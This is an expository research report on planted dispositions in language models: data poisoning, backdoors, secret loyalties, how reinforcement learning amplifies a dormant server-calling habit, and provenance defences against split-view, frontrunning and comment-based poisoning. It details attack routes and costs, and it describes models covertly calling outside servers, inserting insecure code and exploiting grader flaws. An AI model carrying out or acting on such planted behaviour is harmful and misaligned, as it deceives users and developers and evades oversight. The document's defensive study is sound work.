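# Detecting and Neutralizing Planted Dispositions in Language Models Before and During Reinforcement Learning

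## What a seeded disposition is

Data poisoning means deliberately placing material in a machine-learning system's training data so that the system behaves in a way its developer did not choose. Researchers studied it in simpler programs, such as spam filters and image classifiers, before turning to large language models. Much of the work on language models asks whether a planted behaviour survives later training. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, found that it can also grow. They gave two models a planted habit of forwarding the user's question to an outside server. At first the habit appeared in at most 0.2% of responses, so a developer testing either model would have found almost nothing wrong. During ordinary reinforcement learning, it rose to between 40% and 98% on the training prompts, although nobody had tampered with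 that stage.

A seeded disposition is a behavioural tendency that someone deliberately puts into a model through its training data or an earlier saved copy. Both routes make sense only because developers build these models in stages.

### From raw text to a trained model

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. It adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the model better predicts each next token, or word fragment, in a very large body of text. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) reports pretraining its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual material. A shorter period of mid-training followed, with the same objective and about 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen tokens. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions.

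Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on example prompts with good answers, making similar answers more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, explains that SFT usually comes before reinforcement learning because answers can be graded only once they have a regular form.

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own output instead of on answers written for it. The model produces complete responses or sequences of actions, called rollouts. A grader scores them, and training makes rollouts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a person, another model, or a program that checks the result. Because the rollouts come from the model, a tendency it already has can supply part of what the grader rewards.

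Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. The order of the training stages varies. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the usual order, with SFT, then training on preferences between answers, then reinforcement learning. The K2 Team instead trained five specialist copies of its largest model by reinforcement learning, merged them, and applied SFT last. Some developers start from a model they did not train. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes eight stages of further training on a public base model from another organisation, so the new model began with whatever that organisation's training had left in the weights.

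### Who can reach each stage

An outsider can tamper with pretraining data by publishing text where a developer will collect it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on the security of AI systems, call this a "spray and pray" operation because the attacker cannot know whether the text will survive filtering or have the intended effect. Data for SFT and reinforcement learning is mostly private, so tampering with it usually takes an insider, who can also study the filters first. However, some developers use public datasets at these stages, and some train on users' ratings, which a coordinated group could skew. An intruder could also replace a whole checkpoint with a doctored one. Banerjee and Aarne judge nation states the most likely attackers, and insiders and terrorist groups considerably less likely.

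A defender can look for a seeded disposition in four places. They can inspect the training text before the model sees it. They can test a checkpoint's behaviour, examine its internal activity, or compare it with its predecessor. During reinforcement learning, they can check the rollouts and their scores. Afterwards, they can examine the finished model before and during use.

Few defenders have all four. *Olmo 3* (2025) notes that leading work on reinforcement learning builds on models whose pretraining and mid-training data nobody outside the developer has seen. A company that builds on such a model can test the weights it has downloaded but cannot search the text they were trained on.

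### What the definition leaves out

A seeded disposition is a behavioural tendency that someone intended and that a model acquired through training. A factual error, such as the wrong year for a treaty, does not count, because the model has learned something false but its way of acting is unchanged.

An instruction hidden in a prompt is not a seeded disposition, because it is not stored in the model's weights. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines prompt injection as causing a model or application to treat attacker-controlled content as instructions, such as a sentence buried in a web page that an agent reads. The resulting behaviour stops when the page is removed, whereas a seeded disposition is present in every conversation. Injected text may also contain the feature that triggers a seeded disposition.

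A seeded disposition must be planted on purpose, so an accidental quirk does not count. Developers also train tendencies on purpose, such as declining to help with a bomb, but these matter little to a defender when they are disclosed. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* similarly distinguishes between a loyalty that a company documents, which public scrutiny and market pressure can act on, and one it conceals, which they cannot. This section is therefore concerned with seeds that the people training or relying on the model did not choose and do not know about. One example is a secret loyalty, which is an undisclosed orientation towards the interests of a particular actor. A planted habit of writing insecure code would also qualify, even if it served no one so directly.

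### Three hard cases

A mild brand preference is hard to classify as seeded because models have many such preferences that nobody planted. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, notes that well-known brands are overrepresented in pretraining text and that a preference may sometimes reflect a better product. In the experiments in *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), models recommended favoured brands nearly every time when the products were otherwise identical, but those brands no longer dominated once quality differed.

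Lai and colleagues observed both kinds of preference in a single model. Before reinforcement learning, the open-weight model Qwen3-8B mentioned the 3D-printer maker Creality in 64% of its answers to a set of printer questions, and its rival Bambu Lab in 7%. Late in the run, it mentioned Creality in 21% and Bambu Lab in 68%. The outside server had been returning recommendations for Bambu Lab along with its answers, the model had copied them into its rollouts, and training had reinforced them along with the rest of the text. The preference for Bambu Lab is a seeded disposition, and the preference for Creality, as far as anyone knows, is not. Strength does not distinguish the two, since the unplanted preference, at 64%, was nearly as strong as the planted one became.

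The second case is a rule that the model learns from documents. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained small models on web text mixed with documents that stated, in ordinary prose, a false rule about which command an agent should run in certain circumstances. Strictly, such documents plant a belief rather than a disposition, but after clean SFT had taught the largest model to act as an agent, it ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92% of the relevant prompts. The base model had rarely done so.

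Beliefs do not always affect behaviour like this. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), training on synthetic documents convinced a model that exploiting flaws in its grading was compatible with being well behaved, and the model maintained this belief in debate and under hostile questioning. The belief was meant to stop such exploitation from spreading into wider misbehaviour, but it did not. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) show that a belief's effect on behaviour can depend on the model that is trained to hold it. They trained two copies of a checkpoint on documents with opposite claims about what the grader rewards, then tested whether each copy would break an explicit promise to finish a task. When they used a late checkpoint from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, one copy broke the promise 87% of the time and the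 other 9%. With an earlier checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%.

A planted rule counts as a seeded disposition when it changes what the model does. Asking the model whether it believes the rule is not enough to establish this. The change may appear only after a later stage of training, as Hu and colleagues found.

The last case is a habit that apparently nobody intended. In July 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that Grok 4, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, was searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own on political subjects. According to the company's statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and, knowing that xAI had built it, looked up what xAI or Musk might have said. If that is right, the habit was an unintended quirk, like the stray mentions of goblins that OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces to a reward signal.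 But the case for an accident rests on the company's explanation, and from the outside the habit closely resembles a concealed loyalty. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* uses Grok 4 to illustrate what such a loyalty could look like in a deployed system, "whether deliberate or not".

### Why a checkpoint does not show intent

A defender can run a checkpoint to measure how often a tendency appears and on which inputs. The defender can also compare the checkpoint with earlier ones to find out roughly when the tendency arose, but can't tell from either measurement why it arose.

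Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without some assumption about the clean data or the attack, a planted trigger is indistinguishable from a feature the data already contained. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in an image training set without changing their correct labels. The trained classifier then tended to label other things as cats when they wore hats. They also found a similar shortcut in ImageNet, a standard image collection they had not altered, where adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else could push a classifier towards the label "tennis ball". A detector would have no principled basis for flagging the hat but not the tennis ball.

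Every detector relies on such an assumption and fails when the assumption is false. Some require poisoned examples to form a separate group in the model's internal activity. Others require the trigger to be small, or require that poisoned examples not improve accuracy on clean ones. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, meaning the one for which adding a training example changes the model's output most. That is reasonable for an attack designed to work every time, but probably false for a faint preference spread over thousands of texts.

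Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as records of who wrote a text, who had access to a dataset, or what the grader rewarded. Developers often don't need this evidence, because an unwanted tendency is worth removing whatever its origin. But if someone planted the tendency deliberately, that is also a reason to search for others.

### Sorting seeds by three questions

**Is there a trigger?** A trigger is an input feature that switches on a planted behaviour, and a backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when its trigger is present. For example, Hu and colleagues' models never ran the planted command on a standard set of ordinary shell tasks, and did those tasks about as well as unpoisoned models. An untriggered tendency can appear on any input, usually weakly. Some behaviours fall between the two because they depend on conditions that no fixed string captures. In *Narrow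 Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour a particular politician only when a user's views met certain conditions. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of conversations that met the conditions and in no more than 2.5% of those that didn't.

Banerjee and Aarne consider a constant political bias the easiest subversion to find, because repeated questions on sensitive topics will expose it. This argument holds for a strong bias on a subject that evaluators think to test, but it is much less convincing for a tendency that appears in one answer out of 500 on a subject nobody suspects.

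**Is the signal concentrated or diffuse?** The signal is concentrated in Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents, which read like routine technical writing but each state the rule, so a reader who knew the rule could point to it. A diffuse seed spreads its signal over many ordinary-looking texts, none of them suspicious alone. Draganov, Dur and Bhongade (2026) review work in which models picked up traits from data that seemed unrelated to those traits. The form of the data also affects later auditing. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours for *AuditBench* and found that those trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations.

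Lai and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to strengthen a behaviour that earns more reward than the alternatives, leave a neutral one unamplified and suppress one that lowers reward. But reward goes to the whole rollout, so a behaviour that earns nothing itself can still grow. The Bambu Lab recommendations did so because they came attached to correct answers. Suppression may also not remove a behaviour. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that later alignment training deactivates backdoors from SFT without eliminating them. A backdoor whose trigger never appears during reinforcement learning will tend to survive unchanged, which may be why the figure Hu and colleagues measured was 92% after SFT and 93% at the end.

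The worst combination for a defender is an untriggered, diffuse seed that raises reward. None of these experiments tests it. The server-calling habit in the opening example had no trigger and raised reward, but it wasn't diffuse, because each poisoned example showed the behaviour openly.

### Measuring detection

Recall is the share of poisoned items that a detector catches. The false positive rate is the share of clean items that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

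Suppose a collection of one million documents contains 100 poisoned ones, and a filter has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The filter catches 90 poisoned documents but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones, so its precision is 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%. If the collection instead held 10,000 poisoned documents, the same filter would catch 9,000 and wrongly flag 9,900, for a precision of about 48%. Precision rises only because poison is more common, so a precision figure from an experiment with plentiful poison is a poor guide to the filter's precision on a web-sized corpus where poison is rare.

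Precision also doesn't measure what a detector missed. When Lai and colleagues had a language model review a sample of rollouts, one of its 22 flags was correct, a precision of 4.5%. Calculating recall would require knowing how many server calls the sample contained.

Researchers usually measure the behaviour itself by its attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which it appears. This rate depends on how many tries each prompt gets, and the 92% from Hu and colleagues allowed 32. Defenders also need many tries to find a weak tendency. If it appears in 0.2% of responses, they need about 1,500 independent responses for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and must then distinguish it from an ordinary lapse.

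## How reinforcement learning strengthens a dormant behaviour

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a rare habit because it scores a model's answers relative to one another. It strongly reinforces an answer that succeeds when the others fail, whatever produced the success. The arithmetic of this comparison shows how the habit that Lai and colleagues planted could rise from at most one response in 500 to nearly all of them, and why a more weakly planted habit might not become more common.

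### Scoring a group of rollouts

Lai and colleagues trained both of their models with GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper alternative to PPO, an older method that needs a second model to estimate how well an answer should score. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for each prompt and uses their average score as the yardstick. The advantage of rollout *i* is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

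A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose one rollout in a group of four is right and earns 1, while the other three are wrong and earn 0. The mean is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √[(0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4], or about 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the result depends on how one computes the standard deviation. Dividing by three instead of four inside the square root gives +1.5 and −0.5, which changes the size of the advantages but not their signs.

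Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, including any call to an outside server that produced the right answer.

When all four rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect. When three succeed and one fails, each success gets an advantage of only +0.58 and the failure gets −1.73. A lone success is therefore reinforced most strongly, and the reinforcement weakens as success becomes more common.

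### How often training samples a rare behaviour

Training cannot reward a behaviour until a rollout contains it. For Qwen3-8B, Lai and colleagues list settings of four rollouts for each of 16 prompts at every step. If a behaviour appears in 0.2% of responses, the chance that a group of four rollouts contains it at least once is 1 − 0.998⁴, or about 0.8%. With 16 groups per step, such a group would appear about once every 8 steps, or roughly 77 times in a run of 600 steps.

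*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a behaviour must succeed during RL for a model to learn it. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on a puzzle game in which a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes fails and the player has to switch to a hammer. They varied how often the training games showed the switch, then ran GRPO. The best predictor of whether a run learned to switch was the expected number of groups in which at least one rollout switched and won, which they could calculate before the run began. The chance of learning to switch was 10% with 10 expected groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with 80.

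Of 210 runs, 138 learned the switch for none of the game's nine test rules, 53 learned it for all nine, and only 19 fell in between. Where the switch was too rare, reinforcement learning cut its remaining probability by a quarter to a half, because the key kept winning. More training could reverse this. With four or eight times as much, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before. Group size also mattered. With the same total number of rollouts, nine of ten runs learned the switch with groups of 4, but only one of ten did with groups of 256.

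If the curve fitted to this game held elsewhere, and every instance of the behaviour won, a behaviour that started at a rate of 0.2% would have about an 89% chance of becoming common in the 600-step run, compared with about 7% for one that started at 0.02%. The exact figures probably don't transfer, since the models had at most 85 million parameters and a lower learning rate alone could double or triple the number of groups needed. But the chance rises steeply with the starting rate, and an ordinary test could miss the behaviour at either rate.

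### Beating the alternatives

Reinforcement learning strengthens a sampled behaviour only if responses containing it do better than the model's other responses to the same prompt. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) derives a simple version of this rule from the GRPO formula. Training makes any feature of a rollout more likely when it appears in a larger share of the group's successful rollouts than of its failed ones, and less likely when the reverse is true.

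Suppose that in the group with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, only the successful rollout called the outside server. The average reward with the call is then 1 higher than the average without it, the largest possible difference. On an easier prompt, where two of the four rollouts succeed and only one of those two made the call, the difference is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. On a prompt that the model always answers correctly without help, every rollout earns 1 and the difference is 0. Training therefore strengthens this kind of seed mostly on prompts that the model usually gets wrong.

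The rule also explains the Bambu Lab recommendations, which were more common in successes than in failures because they came with the server's correct answers.

Many developers penalise a model for drifting away from its starting point, and the strength of that penalty partly determines how much more reward a dormant behaviour must earn to become common. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) consider an idealised run that reaches its optimum. The log-odds between two responses end up at their starting value plus the difference in reward divided by β, the strength of the penalty. A behaviour at 0.2% starts with log-odds of ln(0.002 / 0.998), or about −6.2. On a prompt where it earns 1 and everything else earns 0, it reaches 50% when 1/β is 6.2, or β is about 0.16. Lai and colleagues list a β of 0.04 for Qwen, which makes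 1/β equal to 25, so the penalty was too weak to have held the behaviour down for long.

Li and Liu call this "tail reweighting" because the behaviour was already in the low-probability tail of what the model could produce. Their formula describes where training would settle, but whether a finite run gets there depends on how often the behaviour appears in its rollouts.

### Amplification in two models

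Lai and colleagues planted their seed during SFT, then ran reinforcement learning on clean questions about mathematics, databases, medicine and other subjects. The prompts did not list any tools or mention a server, so any call to the server came from the planted habit alone. The server held the reference answer to every training and test question. This setup isolates the effect of reward but is also close to the best case for an attacker, who would need to know the questions and keep the server reachable throughout the run.

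On Qwen3-8B, the reported share of training rollouts that called the server stayed at zero for 144 steps, then rose steeply to nearly 100% by step 300. On Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the share began rising around step 40 and reached about 98%. Lai and colleagues repeated the Haiku experiment three times, each with a different random seed. The share rose every time, but only to between 40% and 65%. These repeats account for the low end of their overall range of 40% to 98%. They report no repeats for Qwen.

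The habit was less common on held-out questions from datasets that neither training stage had used. Qwen called the server on about 20% of them and Haiku on about 13%. A developer who tests only on unfamiliar prompts will tend to underestimate the habit, though even a 13% rate is far easier to detect than a 0.2% rate. In a version with a trigger, Qwen made calls on about 30% of held-out prompts that contained the trigger and on none of the others. Haiku made calls on about 73% of prompts with the trigger and about 7% of those without it. Training on a wider range of questions brought Qwen's held-out rate closer to its training rate.

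Qwen's accuracy on the held-out questions rose from about 10% to 30% because the server also had those answers. The run would have looked successful to a developer watching only the scores.

Reinforcement learning also trained some of what the server sent back into the weights. In one experiment, the server added programming examples with a security flaw to its correct answers. Before reinforcement learning, 6% of Qwen's answers to held-out coding prompts contained that flaw. Afterwards, up to 72% did, counting only answers in which Qwen had not called the server. A copy of Qwen that went through the same process without poisoned examples stayed at 2%. In a third model, Nemotron-3-Nano, the rate rose from 12% to at most 22%. Haiku kept calling the server but refused to copy planted brand recommendations.

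Lai and colleagues also trained a second Qwen checkpoint on the same clean data with less poison, ran the same 600 steps of GRPO, and saw no amplification. They conclude that a seed needs a minimum strength. That minimum is hard to determine because they put the weaker seed at 2% of the SFT data but state elsewhere that poison made up less than 1% of the data in their experiments. They also ran this test only once. If chance matters as much here as it did near the threshold in the puzzle game, the same seed might have been amplified on another attempt or with more training.

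### Does higher reward cause the growth?

Lai and colleagues attribute the growth to the higher advantage of rollouts that called the server, and they base this causal claim on the order of events. In the Qwen run, they report that a gap in advantage opened around step 80, before the call rate began to climb around step 160.

These observations conflict with the call rate reported in the same paper, which is "exactly 0%" for the first 144 steps. The average advantage of rollouts that called the server is undefined unless at least one rollout called it. Rounding within a step cannot explain the conflict if each step had 64 rollouts, because a single call would make the rate 1.6%.

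The zero is also hard to reconcile with a starting rate of 0.2%. At that rate, the 9,216 rollouts in 144 steps should contain about 18 calls, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in 100 million. The true starting rate may have been much lower. The largest held-out test had 500 prompts, so the 0.2% could reflect a single call. The two curves may also come from different runs or from measurements at different intervals. The appendix lists 240 steps for Qwen where the main text describes 600, so the appendix may not describe this run.

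The order of events is therefore weak evidence, but other evidence supports the explanation. GRPO by design raises the probability of high-advantage rollouts. In a separate run with a stronger seed, Qwen's accuracy on training questions rose from 44% to 97% as its call rate rose from 2% to 97%. The unpoisoned copy of Qwen never called the server, so the seed was necessary.

The equivalent test for reward would be to plant the same seed and have the server return wrong answers. The formula implies that the habit would then shrink, but Lai and colleagues do not report such a run.

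### Surviving training without growing

Lai and colleagues planted their seeds in SFT, immediately before reinforcement learning. They argue that the stage at which a seed is planted makes no difference as long as the resulting checkpoint has a dormant habit. Hu and colleagues tested a much longer training process, from pretraining to a finished agent, and found a different pattern.

Researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then trained the models on clean data in three stages: supervised fine-tuning (SFT); direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers; and reinforcement learning with GRPO on command-line tasks. With the more effective of two triggers present, the largest model ran the planted command in 3.8% of individual attempts after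 pretraining, 48.7% after SFT, 48.3% after DPO and 50.9% after GRPO.

The behaviour increased sharply during SFT, when the base model learned how an agent formats commands. GRPO then had little effect, probably because its 200 training tasks were ordinary shell problems that gave the grader no instances of the behaviour to reward or penalise.

Hu and colleagues measured persistence, which is whether a behaviour survives training that does not involve it. Lai and colleagues measured amplification, which happens when training samples the behaviour and rewards it. The table compares the main results. The figures for Hu and colleagues are shares of individual attempts on prompts that contain the trigger.

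| Seed | Planted during | Before reinforcement learning | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, no trigger | SFT | 0–0.2% | near 100% on training prompts, about 20% on held-out prompts |
| Lai and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5, no trigger | SFT | 0–0.2% | 40–98% on training prompts, about 13% on held-out prompts |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters, ordinary text as trigger | Pretraining | 48.3% | 50.9% |
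| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters, rare string as trigger | Pretraining | 2.3% | 1.8% |

The small changes in the last two rows are within the noise. Across three repeats, the final rate ranged from 37% to 62% with the ordinary trigger and from 0.2% to 4.0% with the rare one. The smaller models also kept most of the behaviour they had after SFT. Given 32 attempts per prompt, the 1.7-billion-parameter model ran the command on 56% of prompts after SFT and 52% after GRPO.

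The behaviour persisted even when the model was trained on little poison. Hu and colleagues trained one 4-billion-parameter model with poison making up 0.0005% of its training text. After GRPO, it still ran the command on 1.4% of prompts with the rare trigger, again with 32 attempts each. This figure is rough because it comes from one run and the rate is very low, but models pretrained without poison never ran the command.

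Neither study follows a planted behaviour from pretraining until reinforcement learning amplifies it. Hu and colleagues show that a triggered command can survive SFT, and Lai and colleagues show that a habit can grow once it appears in rollouts and raises reward. A planted behaviour could probably do both, but for an untriggered tendency planted in pretraining text, this is an inference from two experiments that each tested something else.

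### Reweighting old behaviour or building new

The closest evidence on pretraining comes from unpoisoned data. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on mathematical text and several collections of worked solutions, each with its own recognisable format. They then trained the models on school mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, mostly PPO. Within the first pass through the problems, nearly all of a model's answers had converged on a single format. GRPO led to the same outcome, but less smoothly.

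Reinforcement learning usually made the most accurate format dominant. One model started with 62% of its answers in one format and 28% in another, and the 28% format, which was more accurate, became dominant. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the first format in pretraining, the starting proportions were similar, but the first format became dominant despite being less accurate, which lowered the model's final accuracy. In a larger model, the format with the smallest starting share became dominant, although another format was more accurate at the start.

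A defender who measures how common a behaviour is in a checkpoint and how well it scores can make a reasonable guess about whether it will grow, but can't be sure. The comparison is inexact because formats at 28% and 62% are far more common than a dormant seed. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model preserved some answers in a losing format but did not change which format won.

If reinforcement learning only reweights what a model can already do, a defender could in principle find every behaviour it might amplify by sampling the checkpoint heavily enough before training. Some practical experience supports the premise. In *What Broke & Why*, reinforcement learning made the model more consistent without widening the range of problems it solved. First-attempt accuracy rose by about two points, while the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three.

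Abdulsalam and colleagues found an exception. They pretrained a small model to rewrite strings of symbols one step at a time, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. The pretrained model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts because it had combined single steps into valid shortcuts. Qwen3-4B showed a similar effect on logic circuits. At four levels of difficulty where the starting model had rarely succeeded in 1,024 attempts, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems within 16.

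The model built those shortcuts from steps it already performed. They failed to develop reliably when pretraining showed the same steps mostly in isolation instead of in long chains. The result concerns useful skills, and none of these experiments shows a planted disposition forming this way. Still, it means that heavy sampling of a checkpoint cannot reveal everything that reinforcement learning might produce from it. The habit in Lai and colleagues' experiments was simpler because the complete behaviour was present from the start and only its frequency changed.

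### What a clean test can rule out

Even a complete behaviour is easy to miss when it is rare. If it appears independently in each response with probability *p*, the chance that *n* responses all lack it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, that quantity must fall to 0.05:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

With *p* at 0.002, *n* is 1,497. A quick approximation is 3 divided by *p*, so detecting a behaviour that appears in 0.02% of responses takes about 15,000 responses. Lai and colleagues used held-out tests of 200 to 500 prompts. With one response per prompt, a test of 200 would miss a 0.2% behaviour 67% of the time, and a test of 500 would miss it 37% of the time. A test that takes only the model's most likely answer to each prompt will usually miss such a behaviour, however many prompts it includes.

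If a behaviour appears in none of 1,500 test responses, its rate is probably below 0.2% but not necessarily zero. Reinforcement learning may still amplify it, because training samples many more responses and reinforces whatever scores well. For example, a behaviour with a rate of 0.02% has about a 26% chance of appearing in the test, but a 600-step run with 64 rollouts per step produces 38,400 rollouts, which would contain about eight instances.

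The calculation also assumes that any response could contain the behaviour. If the behaviour needs a trigger that the test prompts lack, as it does in Hu and colleagues' agents, a larger test will not reveal it.

An untriggered tendency is also hard to detect when clean models show it too. A single insecure line of code or mention of a brand doesn't prove that the tendency was planted, so the defender has to show that the suspect model does it more often than a comparable clean one. Telling a rate of 0.2% from a normal rate of 0.1% takes about 23,500 responses from each model, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A developer can practically do this for one suspected tendency, but would have to score the responses again for every other tendency on the list, and would learn nothing about tendencies missing from it.

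## Provenance: knowing where training text came from

Provenance is a record of where a text came from, who could change it, and what anyone has done to it since. A developer can reject a document because of its origin without knowing what its author hoped to teach the model. Controlling the training text therefore doesn't require a list of suspected tendencies, whereas testing a checkpoint does.

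A provenance record can support three guarantees: the text has not changed since collection (integrity), the developer can name whoever supplied it (a known source), and that supplier would not plant anything in it (a trustworthy source). None of these implies the next, since an unaltered file can come from an unknown supplier and a known supplier can be hostile. Software can check integrity, but judging trustworthiness requires assessing the people who supplied the text.

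### What each safeguard establishes

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing one character gives a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same code as the original. A developer who recomputes the hash after downloading can therefore detect any change made since the curator computed it. SHA-256, the usual standard, needs only 32 bytes per item, or 160 gigabytes for five billion items. But NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, joint guidance that agencies from eight countries issued in March 2026, warns that hashes and signatures miss any change made before publication.

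A dated snapshot is a stored copy of a source as it was at a known time. It gives every later user the same version and lets an investigator compare versions, but it also preserves any malicious edit it contains. The storage needed grows with the size of the corpus and the number of copies kept.

A digital signature shows who vouched for a file, but the person who signed a dataset may never have read most of it. *AI Data Security* (2025), written by the US National Security Agency with American and allied partners, recommends that whoever creates or revises a dataset sign that version. It also recommends a signed, append-only database, where people can add entries but not alter old ones. Each lasting change to an item becomes a new entry, so the record grows with the number of processing steps as well as documents. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the developer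 should abort the run and audit the data.

Only a source restriction, which limits the corpus to approved suppliers, addresses trustworthiness. Someone has to vet each supplier, which quickly becomes impractical. For example, LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, draws on 5.6 million web domains.

### Content that changes between indexing and download

Early web-scale datasets often lacked even a guarantee that their contents were unaltered. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined ten image datasets whose curators published links with labels or captions instead of the images, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Each user downloaded the images from those links. If a domain's registration had lapsed, whoever bought it could change what later users received. Carlini and colleagues called this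 split-view poisoning, because the curator and the user see different content at the same address.

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or in a similar collection, COYO-700M, for $60. To find out whether people still downloaded the datasets, the researchers bought several lapsed domains, served no images from them and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already poisoned them this way and found none.

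Their other attack, frontrunning, targeted Wikipedia, which published snapshots on a predictable schedule. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but an edit made just before a snapshot stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but they estimated from public editing records that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. Account bans and edit limits would probably lower that figure. The median across other languages was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%.

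After the researchers warned the curators, six datasets published SHA-256 hashes of their images. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. These fixes stop split-view poisoning for anyone who uses them, but they also discard a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, even though many had probably changed for harmless reasons such as resizing. Looser hashes that tolerate resizing would keep more images, but an attacker can make a malicious image that passes the check.

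Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikipedia copy articles in random order over 24 hours, which would protect about 90% of them from a single badly timed edit. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted moderators. Giving editors a day instead of five minutes to review changes would raise the share of vandalism they catch from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues do not report that Wikipedia adopted either change. In 2025 the NSA still listed Wikipedia's scheduled snapshots as a risk.

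Neither remedy works for a general web crawl, which has no trusted original to hash and no moderators to review edits. Carlini and colleagues and the NSA suggest checking that sources agree, for example by accepting a caption only if it appears with the same image on many sites. This makes a concentrated attack harder, but it is a weak test for a diffuse seed, whose author has already spread the same message over many pages. It would also discard true information that few sites carry.

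### Comments on genuine pages

An attacker can get text into a crawl without owning a domain or editing an encyclopedia, because many websites publish strangers' comments beneath their articles. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a planted comment would reach a finished training corpus. Its method, HALFLIFE, multiplies the probabilities that a page accepts comments, that the comment survives text extraction, and that the page then survives filtering.

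Researchers looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. To avoid posting anything on real sites, they replaced existing comments in stored copies of pages with short questions and answers. They then processed the copies with the tools that produced Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus of the open Olmo 3 models.

| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all pages remaining |
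|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| Page passes English-language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Page passes quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

If someone tried to comment on every page, about 0.13% of the crawled pages would end up in the corpus with the planted text. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%. Graf and colleagues point out that both figures are larger than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison is loose because the figures for planted text are shares of crawled pages, while Wikipedia's is a share of the finished corpus. Filtering removes many crawled pages, so the planted comments' share of the finished corpus would be higher than 0.13%.

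However, the estimate counts every page with comments as open to an attacker. In a separate count, only 84,429 of 372,883 such pages, or 23%, accepted posts without an account. If those pages pass filtering at the same rate as the rest, the inclusion rate for an attacker without accounts is about 0.03%. Some sites also block automated posts in ways that are not visible in a stored page. The figures come from one public crawl and one set of filters, so they may not apply to a company that collects and filters its own data.

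A few hundred documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. If 0.13% of attempts succeed, getting 250 documents into the corpus would take attempts on about 190,000 pages. Site operators could make this harder by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people post and flagging repetitive comments. Advertisements were a much less effective route. Researchers found no text advertisements in the crawl's more than one million advertising slots, because browsers usually load the content only when someone opens the page.

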